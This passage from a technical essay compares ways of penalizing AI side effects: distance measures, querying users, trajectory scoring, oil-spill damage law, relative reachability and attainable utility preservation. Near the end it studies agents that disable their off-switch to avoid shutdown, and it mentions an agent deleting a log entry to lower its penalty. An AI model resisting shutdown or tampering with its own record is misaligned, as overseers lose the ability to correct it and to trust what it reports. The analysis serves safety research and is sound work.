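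These benchmarks support final-state scoring where a database records everything relevant and someone already knows the right answer. Designing an impact penalty is harder. A benchmark can be scored by checking whether the final database is identical to a baseline that already includes the changes the task requires. An agent doing new work has no such baseline, so the designer needs a distance measure that allows for some change.

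### Choosing the features and their weights

A distance depends on which features the designer lists and how much weight each one gets. In their paper on impact penalties, Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a chemical plant whose AI is penalized for the total mass of waste. Suppose one process releases 10 kg of poison and another, equally productive, releases 12 kg of oxygen. If the penalty weight is low enough for the AI to run the plant, it chooses the process that releases poison. At a high weight it produces nothing, because a closed plant releases no waste. A penalty on all change would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so.

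One remedy is for the agent to ask the user which changes are allowed. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides features into those the agent may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. It could cross a clean carpet or take a longer route that involves moving a box and opening a door, but nobody has told it whether any of this is allowed. It treats every feature it is unsure about as forbidden until the user gives permission.

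Asking about every feature would be tedious, so the algorithm first discards those that no worthwhile plan would change. It then picks a small group of the rest to ask about in a single query. For each possible query, it calculates how much worse the robot could do than if it had asked a different one, and it chooses the query with the smallest worst-case shortfall. In tests on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets, the algorithm found queries as good as those from an exhaustive search and took less computing time.

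The basic rule is stricter than final-state scoring, because the robot may never change a forbidden feature, even if it plans to restore it. Zhang and colleagues also consider "revertible" features, which the robot may change as long as it restores them by the end. For example, a user could let the robot open an inside door if it closes the door again, but forbid it from ever opening the front door because the cat might escape. The user can therefore decide for each feature whether only the final state matters.

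*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that starts out knowing no permitted way to do its task. It tries to ask as few questions as possible before it finds a permitted way or proves that none exists. In a small example with two possible routes, the best order of questions takes 1.7 questions on average, while starting with the route most likely to be allowed takes 2.24.

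Questions like these can replace guesses about what the user minds, but only for features already on the list. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot has a suitable list and that the user understands it. If the list for the chemical plant includes the mass of the waste but not its toxicity, the AI will never ask about toxicity. The calculation can also become impractical, because in the worst case each additional relevant feature doubles the work.

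### When any action changes the outcome

Even with a good list of features, small actions can have large effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI making breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly because of that, and Alice wins. Comparing this world to one without the AI would show a different winner and everything that followed from the result.

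In a chaotic world, where tiny disturbances grow into large ones, almost any action can add a lot to the measured distance. Suppose crossing a room eventually changes the weather enough to add 1,000 to that distance, while breaking a vase adds 1. The task is worth 50, and going round the vase reduces that by 2. The agent will do the task only if the penalty weight λ is below 0.05, but then the penalty for breaking the vase is less than 0.05, so the agent breaks it. At any higher λ, it does nothing. Lindner and colleagues describe this as a choice between an agent that won't act and one that the penalty barely restrains.

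Coarser features help when the differences average out. A region's yearly rainfall may hardly change even if every rainy day falls on a different date. But Lindner and colleagues note that some chaotic effects remain visible at any reasonable level of detail, and the winner of an election is already a coarse feature. An advanced AI might also revise its own features to make better predictions, and then the designer would no longer control how coarse they were.

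Armstrong and Levinstein's main reply is to compare probabilities instead of two particular histories. Before breakfast, Alice has about a 50% chance of winning whether or not the AI serves apricots, so the penalty is almost zero. An AI that rigged the count would raise her chance to nearly 100% and receive a large penalty. Lindner and colleagues recommended this approach in 2021, although they knew of no impact penalty that used it. SafeLife does something similar for patterns that fluctuate at random, by comparing average pictures over 1,000 steps.

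This reply works only as long as the AI can't foresee the chaotic effects. An AI that forecast well enough to know that apricots would raise Alice's chance to 90% would be penalized for serving them. It might foresee a comparable effect from nearly everything else it could do, so it would again have a reason to do nothing. Making the AI worse at forecasting isn't a good solution, because it needs to predict harm to avoid it.

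### Equal distances and permanent damage

A distance can also give the same penalty to two changes when only one of them is permanent. In the box world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, pushing the box one square down or one square to the right moves it equally far, but the agent can undo only the push to the right.

Databases provide a more realistic case. Kaya and colleagues gave language-model agents risky tasks on nine database systems, then tried to recover any lost data. Without special preparation, the systems differed more in what could be restored than in what a mistake destroyed. Cassandra takes a snapshot before anyone empties or deletes a table, and none of its 432 trials ended in permanent loss of protected rows, while 15% did on MySQL and SQLite. The test set-up partly explains these percentages, because it had cleared a MySQL log that might have helped with recovery. Across all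 the systems, only a backup copy was lost in more than half of the trials with permanent loss. Still, a comparison made just after a deletion would show the same missing rows whether or not a snapshot existed.

A supporter of final-state scoring could reply that the comparison should come after an attempt at recovery. Kaya and colleagues count only the losses that remain at that point, which is still a measurement of a final state. But using this as a penalty during training would require carrying out or simulating the recovery each time. The designer could instead add the existence of a snapshot as a feature to distinguish the two deletions, but this requires knowing in advance that snapshots matter and how much weight to give them. Doing the same for every kind of damage would mean listing by hand what can be undone, which a reachability measure is supposed to derive from a model of the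 world.

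## The case for scoring the whole trajectory

Restoring a deleted table gives people their records back, but it doesn't make up for the afternoon they spent without them. Suppose an agent that maintains a hospital's electrical system can finish sooner by cutting power to a ward for an hour. The pumps that deliver painkillers stop, and some patients spend the hour in pain. By evening, the power is back, everyone has recovered, and the ward is exactly as it was.

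Final-state scoring gives no penalty for the hour without power, just as it gives none for soaking the pedestrians with the car. Lost-option scoring gives almost none, because the agent could have switched the power back on at any moment. The agent will therefore cut the power even if it gains very little. Raising the penalty weight λ doesn't help under final-state scoring, because the penalty it multiplies is zero.

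The argument for penalizing temporary harm is that pain is bad for the person who feels it, whatever happens afterwards. Task rewards often already count what happens along the way. In the box world built by Leike and colleagues, the agent loses a point for every step, so a slow route scores lower than a fast one even though both end on the same square. Trajectory scoring likewise counts harm to everyone else as it happens.

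### Adding up harm and setting a budget

Let $c(s,a)$ be the harm done when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The total expected harm of a policy π is

$$C(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $E$ is the average over everything that might happen, $T$ is the last step and γ is the discount factor. The cost depends on the action as well as the state because some harm comes from how the agent acts, such as how fast a car enters a puddle.

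The designer can subtract $\lambda C(\pi)$ from the task reward, as with any other impact penalty. Alternatively, the designer can set a budget $D$ and tell the agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping $C(\pi)$ at or below $D$. Researchers call this a *constrained Markov decision process*, after the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. Suppose the hospital agent has three plans:

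| Plan | Minutes without power | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| One long cut | 60 | 100 |
| A few short cuts | 10 | 90 |
| No cuts | 0 | 60 |

With a limit of 10 minutes, the agent chooses the short cuts. If each minute counts as one unit of harm, it makes the same choice under a penalty with any λ between 0.2 and 3. Lindner and colleagues describe this link in general terms, where λ is the weight on harm that makes a penalized agent behave as if it had a limit.

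A budget is easier to discuss with a hospital than a value of λ, because the staff understand what ten minutes without power means. But the agent isn't penalized for harm within the budget, so it would use all ten minutes for a tiny gain. The limit also usually applies to the average, so a plan with a one-in-ten chance of a 100-minute power cut would meet it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines the two approaches by adjusting λ while the agent runs, with a formal guarantee on how often the agent breaks the rules.

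### Learning the penalty from feedback

Both methods need the cost function $c$, which a designer may not know in advance. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, proposed having the agent learn it from feedback after deployment. They keep this penalty separate from the task reward, partly because the two may have different units, such as minutes spent pushing a box and the cost of cleaning a rug.

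Their agent first works out the best task score it could get, and the user decides how much of that score it may give up to reduce harm. This allowance is called the *slack*, δ. In each state, the agent considers only the actions whose long-run task value is within $(1-\gamma)\delta$ of the best, and picks the least harmful of them. The losses can't add up to more than δ, because the discounted sum of $(1-\gamma)\delta$ at every step is δ.

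The algorithm finds the smallest slack that avoids all harm by solving the task twice, once normally and once with every harmful action forbidden, and taking the difference in cost. Suppose a car crosses 20 squares, three of which have puddles. Each square costs 1 at normal speed and 2 at slow speed. Ignoring discounting, the car needs a slack of 3 to drive slowly through the puddles and avoid splashing anyone.

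Slack limits how much task performance the agent can give up to avoid harm, whereas a budget limits the harm itself. If avoiding the harm would reduce performance by more than the slack allows, the agent causes the harm. The slack method is therefore meant for side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous. The two limits are still mathematically related. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) credits Pineda and colleagues with showing how to turn a constrained process into a series of ranked objectives with slack.

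A longer paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), gives the experiments in detail. They used two simulated tasks on 15-by-15 grids, with five layouts each, and averaged the results over 100 trials:

- **Pushing a box:** each action takes one unit of time. Pushing the box over one kind of surface brings a penalty of 10, and over another a penalty of 5.
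- **Driving:** each square costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle brings a penalty of 10 if there are pedestrians nearby and 5 if there aren't.

The agent could learn these penalties by asking for the exact penalty of randomly chosen actions, asking a person to approve or reject them, letting a person correct it as it worked, comparing its plan with demonstrations, or exploring by itself. A prediction model then extended what it had learned to new situations.

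Random queries and strict approval already reduced harm substantially with 500 questions. Corrections also needed few examples, though someone had to watch the agent constantly. Demonstrations were less reliable because they gave no information about places the demonstrator never went. As the slack increased from 40% to 100% of the calculated minimum, harm tended to fall and the task cost changed very little.

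The researchers also tested an ordinary weighted penalty with λ = 0.8, its best value. It did poorly with a learned model of harm, but with a perfect model it sometimes came close to the best possible result. They had to adapt this method to their setting, so the comparison is better evidence about how hard it is to learn what is harmful than about whether to use a weight or a slack.

Language-model agents can respond to this kind of feedback without a numerical penalty. *The Helpful Agent Problem* tested automatic checks that showed agents which of their earlier code edits had broken something for another team. The results suggest that such checks can help agents keep doing favours, but in safer ways.

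### Passing harm in the standard test worlds

The driving test is unusual because the harm ends by itself when the pedestrians dry off. The agent's description of the state includes the car's position and speed and whether a puddle or a pedestrian is near, but not whether anybody is wet. A penalty that compared final states in this description would miss the splash, while the learned penalty detects the splash because it applies to the action.

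In the better-known test worlds, almost all the harm is still there at the end. Leike and colleagues named theirs the "irreversible side effects" environment. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues used a vase the agent can break and boxes it can push into places where it can't retrieve them. Turner and colleagues included a pacing person, representing a factory worker the agent shouldn't injure, but the program removes this person from the grid on contact. Even the recent *HarvestBench* (2026), which tests whether language-model agents will spend fuel to protect animals, concerns animals the agent would otherwise kill.

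SafeLife, which has patterns that regrow, comes closest to an exception, but Wainwright and Eckersley included those patterns as the right ones for the agent to trample. Later SafeLife experiments in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) scored the pre-existing green patterns at the end of each episode. An agent that wrecked a pattern and rebuilt it before the episode ended would get a perfect score. An agent can therefore do well in all these worlds without learning to avoid temporary harm.

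Some newer proposals for software agents have the same gap. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing agents' actions as an insurer might. The scheme covers payments, emails and database changes, but leaves out any change the agent could reverse freely and at once. Read literally, this exclusion would exempt an hour-long power cut that the agent could have ended with a switch, unless the cut also changed something else the contract covers.

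### Interim losses after an oil spill

American law has charged for temporary harm for decades. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, public officials act as trustees for damaged coasts and wildlife and claim compensation from whoever caused a spill. Under the federal rules, *Natural Resource Damage Assessments* (eCFR, 1996), the claim is meant to return the damaged resources to *baseline*, the condition they would have been in without the spill. It is also meant to compensate the public for *interim losses*, everything lost between the spill and full recovery.

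A polluter can't avoid making up for the losses before a site recovers by pointing out that nature will repair the damage. The planning section of the rules, eCFR's *Restoration Planning Phase*, requires trustees to consider letting the site recover by itself. Even for that option, they must consider further restoration to make up for those losses. They must also estimate how long natural recovery would take.

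The usual way to work out how much is owed is *habitat equivalency analysis*. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the trustee for coastal and marine resources, explains it in *Habitat Equivalency Analysis* (NOAA, 1995, revised 2006) with an invented oil spill. In 2000, oil covers 20 acres of marsh and halves the services the marsh provides, such as food and shelter for animals. Replanting allows recovery to begin in 2002, and the marsh is back to normal at the end of 2009. NOAA measures the loss in service-acre-years, where one unit is everything that a healthy acre provides in a year, and discounts later years at 3%:

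| Year | Service-acre-years lost | Discount factor | Discounted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 10.000 | 1.000 | 10.000 |
| 2001 | 10.000 | 0.971 | 9.709 |
| 2002 | 9.375 | 0.943 | 8.837 |
| 2005 | 5.625 | 0.863 | 4.852 |
| 2009 | 0.625 | 0.766 | 0.479 |
| **All ten years** | **60.000** | | **55.106** |

The polluter pays for this by improving a poor marsh nearby. That marsh starts at 25% of a healthy marsh's services and reaches 100% after ten years, where it stays for good. Each improved acre provides 21.015 discounted service-acre-years over its lifetime. The polluter therefore owes

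$$\frac{55.106}{21.015} = 2.62 \text{ acres}$$

in addition to the cost of replanting the original 20. A final-state measurement in 2010 would have found nothing wrong.

The same calculation covers permanent damage, because trustees continue the sum for ever if the resource won't recover fully. In NOAA's example, a marsh that stayed at half its normal services would lose 10 service-acre-years every year, which add up to about 343 after discounting, and the polluter would owe 16.3 acres. That is about six times what the polluter would owe for damage that lasts ten years, without any separate charge for irreversibility. The sum counts expected losses but leaves out the value of choosing later with better information, so it differs from the charge that Arrow and Fisher proposed. The law also gives irreversible loss special treatment by letting trustees start emergency work before they finish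 their plan.

Jones and DiPinto (2018) found that trustees had relied on the method almost exclusively for ecological injuries. A practical advantage is that nobody has to put a dollar value on a marsh. For animals, NOAA's web page *Habitat Equivalency Analysis* describes a related calculation in "lost duck-years", based on how long the dead ducks would have lived and how fast the population breeds.

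However, the method replaces lost services with similar ones and compensates the public as a whole. That is reasonable for a marsh, but a painless hour for one patient doesn't make up for a painful hour for another. NOAA also warns against using the method when the value of each unit depends on how many are left, and gives the example that one more salmon may be worth far more after a failed harvest. A power cut has the same problem if the pumps have 30-minute batteries, because the second half hour is much worse than the first.

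### Knowing which moments are harmful

To score the whole trajectory, someone has to decide that an hour without power is harmful on a hospital ward but not in a locked storeroom. The electrical change may be identical, but the effects on people differ. Final-state scoring needs judgements like this too, though it can start from the rough rule of leaving things as you found them. No equally good rule covers what happens along the way. A robot that does any work will stand in doorways, make noise and move chairs, and a general distance measure applied at every step would penalize all of it.

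The designer could list the harms that matter and set a limit for each, but Turner and colleagues object that we can't assume such a list is complete. Feedback fills in some of what the designer left out, but only if the agent can perceive what distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed floor type from the information the box-pushing agent could learn from, the agent could no longer tell a push across the rug from a push across bare floor. The feedback then looked contradictory, and the agent became worse at avoiding harm.

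A person giving feedback also has to notice the harm and judge how bad it is. In the same experiments, agents that received only approval or rejection couldn't tell mild harm from severe harm. This mattered most when every route did some damage and the agent had to choose the least harmful one. Trajectory scoring is therefore more work for the designer than final-state scoring, because the designer must judge what happens along the way as well as the result.

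### Charging for one act many times

If a designer values a vase at 10 and subtracts 10 at every step while it is broken, an agent loses 200 if it breaks the vase at the start of a 20-step task but only 10 if it does so at the last step. The vase is equally broken in both cases, and an agent that can't avoid breaking it would learn to break it at the end. Turner and colleagues give repeated penalties of this kind as one reason to use the stepwise inaction baseline, which penalizes each action only once.

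Penalizing the same damage repeatedly can be right, since ten hours without power are worse than one. The vase penalty is wrong because it subtracts the vase's whole value at every step instead of what people lose during that step. If they lose 0.1 per step, then with γ = 0.99 the discounted losses over an endless future add up to 10, which is the value of the vase. The oil-spill rules guard against the same error by banning double recovery, so trustees can't collect twice for one loss.

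This correction creates a different problem if the sum stops when the task ends. An agent that breaks the vase at the start of a 20-step task would now receive a penalty of only about 1.8, because the sum leaves out the later steps, when the vase is still broken. Trajectory scoring therefore still needs some measure of lasting damage, so the designer has to continue the sum after the agent finishes, as NOAA does, or add a final penalty for the losses still to come.

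Charging for changes instead of levels removes the repetition but also removes the point of the method. Let $d_t$ be the amount of damage present at step $t$. If the agent pays for each increase and gets a refund for each decrease, then without discounting its total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(d_t - d_{t-1}) = d_T - d_0$$

Everything in the middle cancels, leaving only the difference between the end and the start. The hospital agent would receive a penalty for cutting the power, and restoring the power would cancel the whole penalty. If restoring the power didn't cancel it, the agent would be penalized once for the cut, but by the same amount whether the outage lasted a minute or an hour.

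### Putting the past into the state

Some harm depends on what came before. In Li and Shi's example of an agent that telephones customers, one call may be fine but a fifth on the same day may be harassment, even if the calls are identical. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that their learning method can't handle a penalty for a whole sequence that can't be divided among its actions, and they suggest that a person could change the surroundings instead, for example by moving a rug. But if the state includes the number of calls made that day, the penalty for the fifth call depends only on the current state and action.

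The designer can go further and put the entire total into the state. Let $z_t$ be the harm so far, starting from zero and growing by

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)$$

After the last action, $z$ contains the total penalty that trajectory scoring would give. Penalizing the final value of $z$ is a penalty on the final state, and it gives the agent the same incentives as trajectory scoring. Lindner and colleagues use a limited version of this technique when they write rewards as functions of the state alone, noting that a state can be extended to include the last action.

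The dispute between final-state and trajectory scoring is therefore partly about what the state contains. If the hospital's final state includes the entry "60 minutes without power", comparing final states will reveal the power cut. Someone who insists on scoring only the final state, but agrees to record how much pain there was, has accepted the substance of the case for trajectory scoring. Somebody still has to observe the harm while it happens and decide how much it counts.

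It also matters who keeps the record. If the penalty depends on the hospital's own log, the agent can lower it by deleting the entry. If it depends on what patients remember, a drug that made them forget the pain would lower it too, although they would have suffered just as much. The designer can avoid both problems by keeping a total that the agent can't alter.

If the state recorded everything that had ever happened, the agent could never return to an earlier state. A lost-option measure such as relative reachability would then treat moving a chair and putting it back as irreversible.

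## The case for scoring lost options

Lost-option scoring treats a side effect as bad because somebody may later want something else from the same world, so the penalty should cover whatever the agent has made impossible or harder to get. Moving a chair and putting it back harms nobody, because anyone who wants the chair somewhere else can still move it there. Smashing a vase does harm, because nobody can use it to hold flowers again.

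Turner and colleagues give a reason to expect that designers will later want something different from the agent. Designers rarely write the right reward at the first attempt, so they watch what the agent does, correct the reward and let it try again. They can easily correct a faulty reward that sends a factory robot to the wrong place, but the correction comes too late if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. The robot should therefore protect its ability to pursue the correct goal, even before anyone has told it what that goal is.

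*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) formalizes this as a game in which a person tells the AI the true goal only after a delay. Until then, the AI does best by keeping its expected performance high across all the goals it might be given. Arrow and Fisher's planner is in a similar position while the botanists are still working.

A lost-option penalty also requires less from the designer than a penalty based on the distance between states. In the chemical plant example, the designer had to think of toxicity and give it a weight. A lost-option penalty instead requires a model of which actions lead to which states, and the agent can learn some of that by itself. It has been hard to find a penalty that grows sensibly with the damage and that a computer can calculate.

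### Getting back to the start

The simplest version rewards an agent for being able to return to where it began. The idea comes from research on robots that learn by trial and error. Most exploration methods assume that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that this is false for most physical machines, such as a model helicopter that crashes while learning to fly. They allowed only *δ-safe* policies, under which a helicopter recalled at a random moment could get home with probability at least δ.

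The agent must also be able to find the way home. Suppose one of two paths leads back and the agent can't tell which. A way home certainly exists, but Moldovan and Abbeel still count the trip as unsafe because no single plan is sure to work. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, and it worked on grids of up to 50 by 100 squares.

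In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained an agent with two policies, one that attempts the task and one that earns reward for returning to states like the starting one. Before each action, the program checks the second policy's estimate of how well it could recover afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the program blocks the action and the second policy takes over. In a small grid, raising the threshold for blocking from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78%, with little or no effect on how long the agent took to solve the task. In a simulated pushing task, the agent eventually earned as much reward as an ordinary agent while needing half as many manual resets.

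Both methods forbid actions, and a ban on irreversible actions rules out the omelette. To get a penalty that a valuable task can outweigh, Krakovna and colleagues defined reachability as a number in their 2018 paper:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi E\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for reachability, separate from the one for rewards. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.99 and the best route takes ten steps, the reachability is about 0.90. If there is no route, it is 0. The *unreachability* penalty is $1 - R(s_t; b_t)$, which measures how hard it is to get from the current state $s_t$ to the baseline $b_t$.

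This penalty reaches its maximum of 1 once the agent does anything that rules out a return to the baseline. Breaking one vase therefore incurs the same penalty as breaking a hundred. In the box world, even the careful route triggers the maximum. An agent that pushes the box to the right can push it back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box and can't return to its starting square. The penalty is 1 whichever way the box goes, so the agent has no reason to avoid the corner.

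Krakovna and colleagues tested this with an agent that learned the box world over 10,000 episodes, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They rescaled the hidden score so that the careful route earned 1 and the route that traps the box earned 0. An agent penalized for unreachability scored 0 with the starting-state, inaction and stepwise baselines, the same as an agent with no penalty.

### Counting all the states that become harder to reach

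Relative reachability looks at every state the agent might want to reach, instead of only the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(b_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\ 0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all states and $|S|$ is the number of states. For each state, the formula compares how reachable it would be from the baseline with how reachable it is now. The maximum with 0 means only losses count. When the box is in the corner, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is anywhere else, but it loses far fewer states when the box is one square to the right. In the experiment, relative reachability scored close to 1 with all three baselines.

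A discount $\gamma_r$ of 1 penalizes only irreversible change, while a lower one also penalizes changes that take time to reverse. Suppose a state would have been one step away if the agent had done nothing, and it is now eleven steps away. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, its reachability has dropped from 0.990 to 0.895, a loss of about 0.095 before averaging. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the loss is zero because the agent can still reach the state. If the state had become unreachable, the loss would be 0.99 with the first discount and 1 with the second.

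Krakovna and colleagues considered a simpler measure that penalizes any drop in *empowerment*, which is roughly how many different futures an agent can reliably bring about. But an agent that smashed a vase and replaced it with an equally versatile bowl might have as many possible futures as before, so it would receive no penalty for breaking the vase. Relative reachability compares states one by one, so a new option can't offset the loss of an old one.

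The penalty grows with the damage, but it levels off quickly when every state has the same weight. In a world whose state records only which vases are intact, an agent that can break vases but not mend them can reach every combination at the start. Breaking one vase rules out half of the combinations, so with $\gamma_r = 1$ the penalty is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 after two broken vases and 0.999 after ten, and the next ninety together add less than 0.001.

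Damage that the task requires can reduce the penalty for later damage in the same way. If the agent must break three eggs for an omelette, each egg halves the combinations still available. Breaking a vase afterwards adds only 0.0625 to the penalty, compared with 0.5 if the agent had broken it first. The return-to-start bonus has a more severe form of this fault, because the agent loses the bonus when it breaks the first egg.

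Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care much more about some states than others. They also note that the formula measures only time, so a state one step away counts as nearly as reachable as before even if getting there would take a lot of resources. Another limit is that the calculation grows very fast. A world with twenty objects, each either intact or broken, has about a million states and therefore about a trillion pairs of states to check, so they propose using a sample of representative states.

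### Goals instead of states

A goal can concern a single object and ignore everything else, while a complete description of the world has to include everything. If the designer gives the agent a separate goal of keeping each vase intact, breaking ten out of a hundred vases makes a tenth of the goals unachievable, and breaking all of them makes every goal unachievable. Turner and colleagues' method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), penalizes changes in how well the agent could achieve a set of extra goals like these.

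Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most the agent could collect for extra goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing for one step. With $N$ extra goals,

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

The program divides the penalty by the scale, multiplies the result by λ and subtracts it from the task reward.

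Suppose there are two extra goals. If the agent waits, it could still collect 10 for one and 8 for the other. If it pushes a crate, it could collect 9 and 5. The penalty is 1 + 3 = 4 and the scale is 18, so at λ = 0.67 the push reduces the agent's reward by about 0.15.

Dividing by the scale keeps the result from depending on the units the designer chose for the extra goals. It also gives λ a natural upper limit of 1 in Turner and colleagues' test worlds, where reaching the goal is worth 1 and ends the episode. After that the agent can achieve nothing for any extra goal, so the penalty equals the scale. Finishing the task is therefore worth 1 − λ, and the agent never finishes if λ is above 1.

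The extra goals don't have to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Even random goals can help protect a vase. In a world with only two states, vase intact and vase broken, half of all random goals give the intact vase a higher reward, and the agent loses something on each of those if it breaks the vase. The other half give the broken vase a higher reward, but the agent loses almost nothing on those by waiting, because it can still break the vase later. With five random goals, the chance that none gives the intact vase a higher reward is 1 in 32.

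More generally, an agent with fewer reachable states can't do better on any goal, apart from small savings in time, and will do worse on many. Very different goals often need the same things, such as working equipment and room to move. Turner and colleagues expected an agent's ability to achieve one goal to correlate with its ability to achieve others. Their box-world result fits this, since five random goals were enough to make the agent choose the careful route.

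The experiments compared versions of the method in five small worlds. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task, and a score hidden from the agent deducted 2 points for causing the side effect. All the penalties used 30 random goals except relative reachability, which used how reachable states were.

| Desired behaviour | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, losses only | AUP, one-step comparison | Full AUP |
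|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a crate out of the corner | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid bumping into a worker | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Leave the off-switch working | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Leave a rescued vase in safety | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Let a pallet reach a person | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

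Relative reachability failed the rescued-vase test because of its inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues left unchanged for the comparison. They expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains as well as losses. The results therefore don't show that measuring side effects by goals is better than measuring them by states. Goals are more practical because the agent needs to learn only one set of values for each goal, instead of checking every pair of states.

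### Gains in ability and the off-switch

Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for becoming more capable because people must be able to correct it, which may involve switching it off. The penalty seems odd if the only concern is lost options, since nobody loses an option when the agent can do more for everybody's goals than before.

Suppose the agent will be switched off in two steps unless it disables the switch. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve any goal. Disabling the switch keeps every goal achievable, so the agent loses no options compared with doing nothing, and a penalty on losses is zero. A penalty on any change is large, because staying on changes what the agent can achieve for almost every goal. Turner's thesis adds a reason to worry about the incentive to disable the switch. It proves that, in a range of situations, most reward functions make it optimal to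 avoid being switched off.

A later version of Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper used a similar world from Turner and colleagues. With the inaction baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, and left it alone when the penalty counted gains too. The result was the same whether the penalty was based on states or goals, so the crucial choice was whether to count gains. With the starting-state baseline, no agent disabled the switch, probably because disabling it is irreversible. The pattern didn't hold in another grid world, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

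Counting gains isn't enough if the comparison looks only one step ahead. An agent that waits one step can still disable the off switch on the next, so it gives up almost nothing by waiting. Turner and colleagues show this with a goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and waiting one step first is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, a difference of exactly 1. At their setting of γ = 0.996, the penalty would have been 250 if the agent had compared staying on with being off. The full version of AUP uses a model of the world to look several steps ahead, assuming the agent does nothing further, so its penalty accounts for the shutdown.

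Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can hinder desirable changes more than penalizing losses does. An agent that repairs a machine or unlocks a storeroom makes many goals easier, and AUP penalizes it for that. The designer has to make the task reward large enough to outweigh this penalty, or accept an agent that tends to avoid improving anything.

### Possible future tasks

Relative reachability and AUP both began as intuitive definitions that worked in small tests. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a measure from a simple assumption, which is that after the current task the agent will get another, unknown one in the same world, with everything left as it was. The agent should value being able to do that task. For now, it receives an extra reward

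$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s)$$

where $F(i)$ is the chance that the next task is $i$, and $V_i(s) = E[\gamma^{N_i(s)}]$ falls with the number of steps $N_i$ the agent would need to complete it. $D$ is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that, and β sets the importance of the future. In their experiments, each future task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely.

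The older bonus for being able to return to the starting state is a special case in which restoring that state is the only possible future task. Once the agent breaks the first egg, it can no longer restore the starting state, so that bonus gives it no reason to avoid further damage. If the probability is spread over many possible tasks, the agent still has a reason to preserve its ability to do the others.

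This basic reward also encourages the agent to stop other people from using things up, since a future task might need them. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing so far. The real agent gets full credit for a future task if it could finish at least as quickly as the imaginary one, and no extra credit for being faster. Suppose the real agent needs $n$ steps and the imaginary one $n'$. In a deterministic world, the credit is

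$$\min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'}) = \gamma^{n'} - \max(0,\ \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n)$$

The last term is the loss that relative reachability penalizes for that state. $\gamma^{n'}$ depends only on the imaginary agent, so the real agent can't change it. A bonus for future tasks and a penalty on lost reachability therefore create the same incentives. If $n'$ is 5, $n$ is 8 and γ is 0.99, the credit is 0.923 and the loss is 0.028, which add up to the $\gamma^{n'}$ value of 0.951.

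The tests used the vase and box worlds and two new ones based on the puzzle game Sokoban. The new worlds contain two or three coins and the same number of boxes. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so the task itself is irreversible. The agent can reach the coins faster by shoving boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them. The figures are average numbers of side effects per episode:

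| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, approximate | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

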